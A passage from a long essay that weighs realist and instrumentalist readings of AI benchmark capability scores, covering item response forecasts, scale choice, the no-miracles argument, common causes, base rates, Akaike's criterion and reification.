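AI models with higher index scores still tend to have longer horizons, and the number of index points per doubling of the horizon has stayed roughly constant. But forecasts of horizons in hours have been off by a factor of two or three.

### Forecasts for single questions

A benchmark score is an average over many questions. Ho and colleagues point out that when these scores are the basic unit of the fit, splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. Using single questions as the unit avoids this problem and allows more detailed forecasts, of whether a given AI model will get a given question right.

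An item response model requires an estimate of how hard each question is. Analysts normally get this estimate from the answers, but a new question has none, so they have to estimate its difficulty from the question itself.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, take it from the wording. Software turns each question's text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a neural network turns that list into a few latent characteristics. Each AI model has a matching list of capabilities. Its log-odds of success are a baseline plus the products of the matching entries, added up:

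log-odds = baseline + u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + …

Here the u's belong to the AI model and the q's to the question. In August 2026 the researchers reported results for 11 scenarios, such as mathematics and factual knowledge. They held out a fifth of the questions in each scenario and measured predictive accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

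The AUC can measure how well the method predicts which AI models will get a given question right, or which questions a given AI model will get right. Within a scenario, the method did well at both. When the researchers fitted it on one scenario and applied it to another, it kept some of its ability to rank AI models, depending on how similar the scenarios were, but its ranking of questions fell much closer to chance. The reported values overstate typical performance because they are 90th percentiles, meaning that nine tenths of the AI models or questions had lower AUCs.

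This result is weaker evidence against latent abilities than it looks. To rank questions for one AI model, the method has to estimate difficulty from wording, and a rule for doing that in mathematics may be useless for factual questions even if the same abilities matter in both. Another comparison in the paper is harder for a realist to explain. The method consistently beat a one-dimensional model at ranking AI models, but it did not consistently beat a regression that treats each AI model separately and has no shared latent dimensions. If the shared dimensions were responsible for the good forecasts, leaving them out should have worsened the forecasts more.

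In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) began by listing 35 mathematical abilities that people can name, including areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and processes, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model labelled which abilities each question requires, and experts checked a tenth of its labels. From the answers of 41 AI models, the researchers estimated how much of each ability each model has. Their labels are only yes or no, whereas other researchers grade how much of an ability a question requires.

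With a tenth of a benchmark's questions held out, the average AUC for ranking questions was above 0.81. When the researchers estimated abilities on one mathematics benchmark and predicted answers on another, the average AUC was between 0.77 and 0.81. These values are much higher than Shang and colleagues' results across scenarios, but the task was easier because all three benchmarks were about mathematics. For physics, chemistry and computer science, each with its own list of abilities, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79.

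The ability estimates were also somewhat stable across mathematics benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten questions in every benchmark, 14 had estimates that correlated at more than 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with a one-dimensional item response model, which scored exactly 0.50. That score was inevitable because they gave every unseen question the same difficulty and discrimination, so a model with only one ability had to predict the same chance of success on all of them. Their own method could use the ability labels to distinguish the questions. The comparison therefore shows that the labels carry information about which questions are hard, but it doesn't show whether 35 abilities predict better than one. A fairer comparison would use a model with a single ability and estimate each question's difficulty from the same labels.

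### Zero, unit and interval

GPT-5's capability is 2.65 in the paper and 150 on the public index. Both values are valid because the formula uses only the difference C − D, multiplied by α. Predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all multiplied by 10 and every slope is divided by 10. For GPT-4 on the invented benchmark, 3 × (1.6 − 2) and 0.3 × (16 − 20) both equal −1.2. The researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. In the paper they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and for the public index they fixed the scores of two AI models.

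Ratios between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale but only 1.2 times on the public scale. Celsius has the same limitation, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, but it is still an interval scale, which means a one-degree step is the same size everywhere. Epoch makes a similar claim for its index, where going from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

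Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, denies this. He argues that the intervals come from the S-shaped curve, which the researchers chose. With a slope of 1, raising a score from 27 to 50 per cent takes one unit of capability, and raising it from 50 to 88 per cent takes two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, on which the second step is only about 1.65 times as long as the first. The curve and the line fit the scores almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868, so the scores don't show which is right.

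Lewis concedes that this makes little difference to the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same AI models, so any sensible curve would give a similar chart. He objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If we assume only that more capable AI models score higher, we can infer the order of the AI models from the data but not the distances between them.

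This matters for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, with a focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and that their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The new AI models of that period were good at these same tasks. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the change in tests, though Lewis says his evidence is far from conclusive.

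Time horizons don't solve the problem. Minutes have a true zero and a fixed unit, but nobody knows whether an extra hour always represents the same gain in ability. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. Lewis observes that if ability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that implausible result, but the steps are still uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

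A realist can accept nearly all of this. The common-cause claim doesn't require equal intervals, and neither does local independence, because whether two AI models have the same value of the latent variable doesn't depend on the distances between models with different values. If we relabeled 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65 as 1, 2 and 3 and adjusted the curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same.

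Temperature, an example Lewis also uses, affected thermometers long before anyone had a theory that gave it an even scale. Capability may likewise lack a proper unit only because the science is young.

Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but thermometers made with them nearly agree, and their makers could check them against the freezing and boiling points of water. The capability index and the time horizon are related exponentially, and AI researchers have few fixed points for checking either measure. Until they have more, a realist can defend the ranking of AI models as at least roughly a ranking by ability, but has no good grounds for saying that ability itself grew twice as fast after April 2024.

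## The realist case: abilities as the best explanation of successful forecasts

Ruan and colleagues' formulas kept working on stronger AI models that came out later, which is hard to explain if benchmark scores don't reflect anything that models have in different amounts.

Philosophers of science call this kind of reasoning the no-miracles argument, after Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, our best theories make astonishingly accurate predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, and we should prefer an explanation that doesn't involve a miracle. The personality psychologists Robert McCrae and Oliver John argued similarly in 1992 for the five-factor model, which describes people by five traits. They doubted that mere fictions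 could account for what happens in people's lives.

Applied to AI models, the argument looks like this:

1. A few numbers per AI model, estimated from some benchmarks, successfully forecast performance on others, even for models much stronger than those behind the formula.
2. If the numbers stand for abilities that AI models have in different amounts, and both the old and the new tasks require those abilities, such forecasts should succeed.
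3. If there are no such abilities, the success is a remarkable coincidence.
4. When one hypothesis makes a success likely and every alternative makes it a coincidence, that hypothesis is probably at least approximately true.

The realist concludes that the numbers probably stand for real abilities. The forecasting record supports the first premise, apart from failures like the phonetic alphabet task. Most of the disagreement is about whether successful forecasts would be a coincidence if there were no shared abilities.

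Van Fraassen questioned whether success needs explaining at all. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the survivors are successful for the same reason that surviving organisms are well adapted. One could say the same of forecasting formulas, since Ruan and colleagues settled on three components partly because three worked best. *Does the no-miracles argument apply to AI?* (Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, 2024) repeats the philosopher Jarrett Leplin's reply that tough qualifying rounds explain why Wimbledon finalists in general are great players, but not what makes any particular finalist great. Similarly, selection explains why a published formula fits the data its creators already had, but not why it went on working for later AI models, which had no influence on the choice.

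### Correlations and common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle that applies directly to correlations, and so to score tables. It appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it for two events A and B that happen together more often than they would if they were independent:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

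According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if A and B are correlated, then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C is the only common cause, A and B are independent once we know whether C happened. Reichenbach called this screening off, and it is the same idea as local independence.

His example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights, and that each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10 per cent chance on other nights. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on 0.17², or 2.9 per cent, of nights. Instead, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 7.3 per cent, of nights. But within the nights with tainted food,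 or within the others, knowing that one actor is ill doesn't help predict whether the other is.

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. A good mathematics score doesn't cause a good reading score, because taking a test doesn't normally change a model's parameters. This leaves a common cause, which the realist proposes is an ability. There may be several common causes, in which case holding one of them fixed won't remove the whole correlation. The poor results that Ruan and colleagues got with one component therefore count against a single shared ability, but not against shared abilities in general.

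But it is too easy to find a variable that screens off a correlation. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1981 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti. For three questions with right-or-wrong answers, a suitable latent variable exists whenever the answers have a joint distribution, which they do if the same test-takers answer all three. For example, the variable could have one value for each of the eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Test-takers with the same value gave identical answers, so no correlation remains within each group. This variable only restates the answers, though, and can't forecast anything about a fourth question. A realist needs variables that are much simpler than the scores and also predict new scores.

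Some correlations have no common cause. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen for centuries, so years with a high sea level tend to be years with expensive bread, though nothing connects the two. Defenders of Reichenbach's common cause principle reply that it covers only correlations in independent samples from a stable population, and that successive years aren't such samples. This defence is awkward for a realist about AI abilities, because AI models aren't independent samples either. They come in families, developers copy what worked before, and scores on most benchmarks have risen year after year. A realist therefore can't rule out a mere shared trend by appealing to the principle, and needs separate evidence to do so.

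### What users of latent variable models take for granted

Borsboom and colleagues argue for realism from the way people use latent variable models. They think this use is coherent only if the latent variable exists independently of the data. They argue against the idea that the variable is a "numerical trick", only a weighted total of the scores.

That idea implies that every test has its own latent variable. If a test has questions a, b and c, the total for a and b is one quantity and the total for b and c is another, so it makes no sense to ask whether all three questions measure the same thing. Yet psychometricians routinely ask this. Ho and colleagues' capability scale raises the same problem for the idea, because it can compare two AI models that have no benchmark in common. If capability were just a total, the two models' scores would be totals of different things.

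Their next argument starts from the possibility of error. Suppose John's estimated intelligence is higher than Jane's. Psychometricians accept that Jane may still be more intelligent, and they can calculate the probability of such a mistake. But then there must be "something to be wrong about", namely the true positions of John and Jane. By this reasoning, anyone who attaches a margin of error to an AI model's capability score assumes that the model has a true capability.

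Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model can fit the data perfectly without being true. Two models can predict exactly the same correlations even though one has a single latent variable and the other has two. If truth were only a matter of fit, assuming that one of them was true would be the same as assuming that the other was. We could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one, which makes no sense.

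All this shows what people assume, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Borsboom and colleagues concede that they have shown only that the realist interpretation is the natural one, and that another may be possible. An instrumentalist could treat a margin of error as a forecast of how much the number would change if the AI model took many more tests. The argument also applies only to factor models and item response models. Ruan and colleagues used principal components, which everyone agrees are summaries of the scores, so the most impressive forecasts come from a method that doesn't require realism.

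The philosopher Brian Hood defends a more cautious position. He distinguishes the belief that latent traits exist from "minimal epistemic realism", the belief that evidence could in principle justify claims about unobservable things. His 2013 article *Psychological Measurement and Methodological Realism* identifies three practices in psychometrics that presuppose at least minimal epistemic realism. *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* (Hood, 2008) discusses them at greater length.

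Some psychologists choose a model in which the latent variable causes the scores, when a model in which the scores make up the variable would also fit the data. If they then test the causal model on new data, they must think the data could support it, though they needn't already believe it. Some psychologists have also shifted from comparing people to studying each person over time. This requires difficult statistics, and Hood sees no point in the effort unless it can produce evidence about psychological processes.

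Estimating ability is the practice that requires the strongest commitment to realism. If Eka does better than Nino on an intelligence test, psychologists infer that Eka is more intelligent, and further tests can make them more confident. Hood argues that this commits them to the existence of the ability, since otherwise the estimates would have nothing to converge on. Placing a new AI model on a capability scale is much the same practice.

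However, Hood makes an exception for people who use an item response model only to predict answers. They need no realism of any kind, and forecasting benchmark scores is such a use. Hood's argument therefore applies to a developer who announces that its new AI model is more capable than a competitor's, but not to one who only wants to predict the AI model's scores.

### From AlphaFold2 to benchmark scores

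Putnam was thinking of theories that scientists state in words and equations, such as those of physics. Rowbottom and colleagues ask whether his argument also applies to machine-learning systems, which find their own patterns in data. Their example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. At the CASP14 competition, its median error for the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)

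A neural network doesn't consist of sentences that could be true or false, so Rowbottom and colleagues replace approximate truth with accuracy, which a map can also have. They also argue that, according to the leading naturalistic theories of mental representation, a system can represent things without having intentions. They conclude that if the success of scientific theories is good evidence that they are approximately true, then the success of systems like AlphaFold2 is good evidence that they represent their targets accurately. They don't claim that either inference is sound, and they acknowledge that an antirealist could use the parallel to discredit both.

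In their example, the AI, AlphaFold2, makes predictions about proteins, whereas in observational scaling laws a small statistical formula makes predictions about AI models.

Much of the argument still applies. It doesn't require a theory stated in words, so it can apply to a formula with three weights and a constant. Ruan and colleagues wanted the formula for inexpensive forecasts, but a formula built for purely practical reasons can still represent something accurately.

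Rowbottom and colleagues also argue that a successful prediction is evidence for the accuracy of everything used to make it, taken together, and not for each part separately. Leverrier predicted Neptune's position partly from the Titius-Bode law, a rule about the spacing of the planets that isn't even approximately true. Similarly, an accurate forecast of GSM8K scores doesn't show that each of the three components corresponds to an ability. Some realists believe only in the parts of a theory that are essential to its successful predictions. In Ruan and colleagues' method, those parts would include the equation that links capabilities to new tasks but not the one that links capabilities to compute, which the forecasts don't use.

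The comparison with AlphaFold2 doesn't automatically support the conclusion about abilities. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape of a protein, which biologists can determine by experiment, whereas a forecasting formula predicts scores. An instrumentalist could accept that the formula represents those scores perfectly. To get from scores to abilities, a realist has to add that a formula couldn't keep predicting the scores correctly without also representing what produces them. A similar premise is more plausible for AlphaFold2, because its designers built in knowledge about how proteins evolve and which shapes are geometrically possible. Ruan and colleagues' formulas contain no comparable knowledge of how AI models work.

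### The base-rate objection

*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) quotes the philosopher Colin Howson calling the usual no-miracles argument "thoroughly fallacious". The fallacy he meant is familiar from medical tests. Suppose a test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, all 10 test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. Predictive success is like a positive test result, in that how strongly we should believe a hypothesis afterwards depends on how probable it was beforehand.

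Bayes's theorem makes this precise. Let A be the hypothesis that the dimensions stand for real shared abilities, and S the success of the forecasts:

P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) / [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Suppose somebody gives A a prior probability of 0.1 and thinks that success is 95 per cent likely if A is true. If success is still 30 per cent likely when A is false, the probability of A rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.27), or 0.26. If success is only 2 per cent likely when A is false, it rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.018), or 0.84. Here are the results for two other priors as well:

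| Prior probability of shared abilities | Success 30% likely without them | Success 2% likely without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

These inputs are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them, but they show how strong the coincidence premise has to be. Someone who starts by giving shared abilities a probability of 0.1 should end up thinking them more likely than not only if success without them had a probability below about 11 per cent.

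The successful tasks in Ruan and colleagues' forecasts aren't separate pieces of evidence for shared abilities, because the tasks aren't independent. The same AI models attempted them all, and the forecasts came from the same few components, so whatever makes one forecast succeed may well help the others. Three successes, each 95 per cent likely with shared abilities and 30 per cent likely without, would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.78 only if they were independent.

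Dawid and Hartmann (2017), in *The No Miracles Argument without the Base Rate Fallacy*, defend a version of the no-miracles argument that uses the track record of a whole field. Rowbottom and colleagues give an example. Suppose 30 per cent of the theories in a field succeed, and that success is 90 per cent likely for an approximately true theory and 10 per cent likely for any other. The base rate p, the share of theories that are approximately true, can then be calculated from the track record instead of assumed. Since 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.3, p is 0.25. A successful theory is therefore approximately true with probability 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75.

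However, this version still requires an assumption about how often false theories succeed. Raising that rate from 10 to 25 per cent lowers p to about 0.08, and the probability that a successful theory is approximately true falls from 0.75 to 0.23. Nobody knows what share of formulas for forecasting AI performance succeed, because the field is very young and researchers are less likely to publish a formula that failed.

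Others, such as Worrall in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, object to putting the argument in terms of probabilities at all. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, agrees that a purely probabilistic version is unlikely to succeed, but thinks that treating the argument as inference to the best explanation would limit it in other ways.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use the missing base rates to explain why the general debate about realism never seems to get anywhere. They separate wholesale arguments, about science as a whole, from retail ones, about particular things such as atoms, and hope that this helps identify the productive debates. The question about AI abilities is a retail one, so it is better to ask how likely these particular forecasts would have been to succeed without shared abilities than how often successful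 theories are true.

### The best of a bad lot

A realist who gives up on probabilities can still compare the available explanations and choose the best. Van Fraassen objects that they may all be bad. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium caused many of them. Before that, a doctor could have carefully compared the usual explanations and still got the wrong answer.

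The objection also affects the Bayesian version, because "no shared abilities" includes explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose shared abilities have a prior probability of 0.1 and would make success 95 per cent likely, and we put the chance of success without them at 2 per cent because all the rivals we know of are poor. After a success, the probability of shared abilities is 0.84. If an unknown rival also has a prior of 0.1 and makes success 95 per cent likely, that probability falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.095 + 0.016), or 0.46.

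Van Fraassen granted that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have. Peter Lipton, a philosopher who defended inference to the best explanation, replied that scientists use background theories to rank them, so the ranking can be reliable only if those background theories are mostly right. The background theories were once candidates too, so scientists must often have had good candidates to choose from. This argument is more convincing for physics than for AI evaluation, where researchers have little established theory about why one AI model outperforms another.

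*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* contains a much bolder reply, that "no other good explanation is possible" for the success of science. This claim is clearly too strong for benchmark scores, since AI models also share training data, among other things.

A more modest response is to make the hypothesis so general that it has few unknown rivals. If Reichenbach's principle covers the correlations between scores, and no score causes another, some common cause must exist even if nobody has thought of the right one. But this conclusion is much weaker, because the common cause could be something other than an ability.

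The best remedy is to detect the same thing in a different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism gives the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both light and electron microscopes. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so they are unlikely to produce the same illusion. Principal components, item response models and METR's time horizons all depend on how AI models do on tests, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that the abilities are real.

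### How far up the ladder

Rowbottom and colleagues' version supports only the predictive claim. If a successful formula represents its target accurately, and its target is a set of scores, the conclusion is only about scores. Borsboom and colleagues' argument concerns the common-cause claim, but it shows that people who interpret factor models literally are committed to the claim, not that the claim is true. The same is true of Hood's practices, most of which require only that evidence could support the claim.

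Reichenbach's principle gives a reason to believe that the correlations have a shared cause, provided they aren't just a common trend, but it doesn't show that the cause is an ability. The no-miracles argument, in its Bayesian form, can support the full claim that shared abilities cause the correlations. With a prior of 0.1, it makes shared abilities probable if the forecasts had a 2 per cent chance of succeeding without them, but leaves them improbable if that chance was 30 per cent.

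None of these arguments establishes the inner-ability claim, and Borsboom and colleagues explicitly decline to make it. The theatre company example shows why a common cause isn't enough. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064 / 0.073, or about 88 per cent. On the other 12 per cent of such nights, they fell ill for separate reasons, even though tainted food is a common cause of their illnesses. A shared ability could likewise explain why scores correlate across a hundred AI models without having produced a particular model's high scores.

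## The instrumentalist case: dimensions as useful summaries

The realist argument depends heavily on how likely forecasts like those of Ruan and colleagues would have been to succeed if AI models had no shared abilities. Instrumentalists can argue that the chance was not small, because simple summaries of test scores often work well whatever produces the scores. They can also deny that a formula's success is a reason to believe in underlying abilities.

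### Accepting a formula without believing in abilities

Van Fraassen introduced constructive empiricism in 1980 as an alternative to realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that whatever they imply about observable things is true. On this view, accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

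Unlike older instrumentalists, van Fraassen takes theories literally. On his view, "GPT-5 has more capability than GPT-4" is either true or false, but someone can accept the capability scale without deciding which. He thinks scientists immerse themselves in the language of a theory they accept, so a developer can call a new AI model more capable while committing only to a forecast about its scores.

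Believing that a model is empirically adequate is already risky, because it means believing that the model fits future events as well as past ones. A realist might argue that anyone who accepts this risk may as well believe in the abilities too. Van Fraassen answers that it isn't a principle of reasoning that we "might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb". Believing in the abilities adds a way to be wrong without making any forecast more accurate.

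Van Fraassen also has an answer to Hood's point about estimation. Realists say that Robert Millikan discovered something about electrons when he measured their charge, but van Fraassen says he filled in a value that atomic theory had left blank. By the same reasoning, Ho and colleagues' figure of 2.65 for GPT-5 fills in a blank in a formula, and further tests only make the figure more useful for forecasting scores.

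Sometimes the number even drops out of the answer. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how fast training methods are improving. Within three families of Llama models, capability rose on average by 0.168 units each time training compute grew by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At the frontier, better methods alone added about 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. With a unit of capability ten times smaller, both inputs would be ten times larger and the answer would still be 6. (It is a rough answer, since the uncertainty across the three families runs from 1 to 50.)

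The modellers often sound like instrumentalists. Ho and colleagues treat their single number as a useful simplification, and Ruan and colleagues calculate their capability measures directly from scores. But neither group is consistent. Ruan and colleagues call their components general, reasoning and programming capability, and Ho and colleagues wonder whether a version with more dimensions would reveal "distinct latent components of model ability".

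A realist's best reply to constructive empiricism is that it casts doubt on too much. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can perceive with their unaided senses. That excludes electrons, the bacteria that cause stomach ulcers, and the parameters of an AI model, which computers store as electric charges. So someone who believes in bacteria but doubts that AI models have latent abilities can't base that doubt on van Fraassen's view, and needs a reason that applies to score tables in particular.

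### Why a false model can predict better

Statistics supplies one. A model with many adjustable numbers can match the accidents in its data as well as the pattern, which makes its forecasts worse. This is called overfitting. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain what simplicity has to do with accurate prediction. Their paper was *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. Akaike's estimate of how well a model will predict new data is

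log L − k

L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model assigns to the old data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. On average, each parameter raises log L by about half a unit by fitting noise in the old data, and lowers the log probability of new data by about another half, because the noise there is different. Subtracting k from log L corrects for both effects.

Suppose an AI model's true level is 62 in mathematics and 58 in coding, and that short tests measure each with a random error of about 5 points. The tests give 57 and 61. The true statistical model has a separate number for each subject. A rival statistical model falsely assumes that the two levels are equal, so it uses the average, 59, for both.

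| | Two numbers (true model) | One number (false model) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 57 and 61 | 59 and 59 |
| Error in mathematics | 5 | 3 |
| Error in coding | 3 | 1 |
| log L, compared with a perfect fit | 0 | −0.16 |
| log L − k | −2 | −1.16 |

The false model's estimates are closer to the true levels on both subjects, and Akaike's formula, which doesn't use the true levels, also gives it the better score. Over many repetitions, the false model, which uses one number, has a typical error of 4.1 points, compared with 5 for the true model, which uses two. But if longer tests cut the random error to 1 point, the true model becomes more accurate, with a typical error of 1 point compared with 2.1 for the false model.

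Sober later defended a form of instrumentalism on this basis in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework* (2002). Scientists often keep using models they know are false, and Akaike's framework explains why this can be sensible.

The number of dimensions in AI forecasts may also reflect how much data was available. Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for subtraction got worse with a fourth component, which is consistent with overfitting. Three may be the most components that data from 47 AI models can support, and the best number might be higher with more data, in which case three isn't a count of abilities.

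Van Fraassen likewise treats simplicity as a practical virtue and calls it absurd to think the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. People may also favor single causes too strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2007 experiment by Lombrozo in which participants chose either one disease or a pair of diseases to explain a patient's symptoms. Most preferred the single disease until the pair was ten times as likely.

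Still, the penalty for extra numbers explains only why a simple model can beat a complicated one that fits about as well, not why so few numbers fit well. In the example, the one-number model predicts better on average only if the true levels are less than about 7 points apart. With levels of 62 and 30, its predictions would be very poor. Its success is therefore evidence that it is nearly right about something, and the no-miracles argument claims only approximate truth.

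Akaike's theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, so it does not guarantee that a formula fitted to weak AI models will work for much stronger ones.

### What a high percentage of variance means

Ruan and colleagues found it surprising that one component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance in their scores. The figure is less surprising given how strongly benchmarks correlate. Suppose there are p tests, each rescaled to variance 1, and every pair correlates at r. By symmetry, the first component gives each test the same weight, 1/√p. Its variance is the sum of all the entries in the correlation table, divided by p. There are p ones on the diagonal and p(p − 1) entries equal to r, so the variance is 1 + (p − 1)r. The total variance of the tests is p, which makes the first component's share

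(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

If 12 tests all correlate with one another at 0.73, the first principal component explains 9.03 / 12, or 75 per cent, of the variance. As the number of tests grows, this share approaches the correlation, 0.73. The percentage mostly restates the average correlation, so it shouldn't count as extra evidence for a general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed with his model of overlapping elements that tests can correlate positively without a general ability.

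A realist can reply that the formula takes r as given, when the interesting question is why r is 0.73 and not 0. The formula also doesn't fully explain Ruan and colleagues' table. If eight tests all correlated at 0.77, the first component would capture 80 per cent of the variance and each later one only about 3 per cent. The top three would together capture 86 per cent, but in the table they capture about 97. Some of the difference may arise because the researchers didn't rescale their benchmarks. The rest would have to come from groups of benchmarks that correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest.

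### Low rank in large tables

Another argument is that large data tables tend to have few dimensions, whatever they are about. A table's rank is the smallest k for which every entry can be reproduced from k numbers for its row and k for its column, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, asked why tables of film ratings, medical records and genetic data are so often close to low rank.

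Udell and Townsend assume that each row and column of a data table has a possibly very long list of hidden characteristics, and that a smooth function turns a pair of lists into a table entry. They prove that a table of lower rank can then match every entry to within a fixed error, and that the rank required grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. They call this "bad news for those who attempt to find meaning in low rank structure". For example, a few dimensions might fit people's film ratings even if thousands of features of a film affect those ratings, so the dimensions needn't correspond to genres.

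The result is much weaker for score tables than it sounds. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, accepts the proof but shows that Udell and Townsend misdescribed what it establishes. Their limit on the rank contains constants that depend on the number of hidden characteristics, and in the proof these constants grow very rapidly. Budzinskiy proves a limit that doesn't depend on that number for some narrower kinds of function, but it is useful only for enormous tables. In his simplest example, with an error of 0.1, the limit is uninformative until the table has about 19,000 rows and as many columns. With 100,000 rows and columns, the limit is still 21,713.

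Ruan and colleagues' table has 77 rows and 8 columns, so its rank can't exceed 8. Udell and Townsend's formula gives an upper bound above 300, which doesn't narrow the range further.

Udell and Townsend also ran a simulation on tables with between 300 and 3,000 rows, which is closer to the relevant size. They gave each row and column 1,000 characteristics, and for the larger errors they allowed, the rank grew slowly. But the entries depended only on the distance between points, and random points in that many dimensions are all about equally far apart. Nearly every entry was therefore close to 0.135, with a typical deviation below 0.01, so there was hardly any structure to capture when errors of up to 0.03 were allowed.

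The theorem also assumes that rows and columns have hidden characteristics. It is a good reason not to equate the number of dimensions with the number of abilities, but it can't show that there are no abilities.

### Reification

Stephen Jay Gould made the most famous version of the instrumentalist complaint in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and other intelligence researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. They extracted a factor from test scores, named it intelligence, and then used it to explain the scores. Explanations of AI models can easily become circular in the same way. For example, an AI model's high general capability doesn't explain why it codes well if that capability is an average that includes its coding score.

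In *Reify This* (2026), an essay in The Ideas Letter, Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht revive the charge against AI research. They point out that analysts can extract a component from data about oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews, and that somebody will find a story to go with it. They also quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that in human affairs "everything is correlated with everything".

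The essay is about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, not benchmark scores. It mainly criticizes the sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds recurring patterns in another network's calculations. The three writers consider this a modern form of factor analysis and object to researchers letting language models name the patterns. In one case, a pattern associated with the text "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was labeled "numeric values and related words".

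Nobody has named a benchmark dimension quite that badly, but the names are still guesses, as Maia Polo and colleagues admitted about theirs.

Reification is a mistake in reasoning, but a conclusion reached by mistaken reasoning can still be true. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors, now called genes, from the proportions of pea plants with different traits, long before anyone could identify a gene. A critic at the time could have called the factors a bookkeeping device.

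The oak trees are also a poor comparison. If four columns are unrelated, r is 0 and the formula gives the first component 25 per cent of the variance, the same share as any single column. Even with Meehl's ever-present weak correlations, say 0.2 between each pair of 12 tests, the first component's share is only 27 per cent. Nobody would expect a component made from oak trees and boat speeds to predict a fifth column, either.

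### What a summary can't guarantee

That last point is the realist's strongest reply. However well a summary describes the old scores, it need not extend to a new test.

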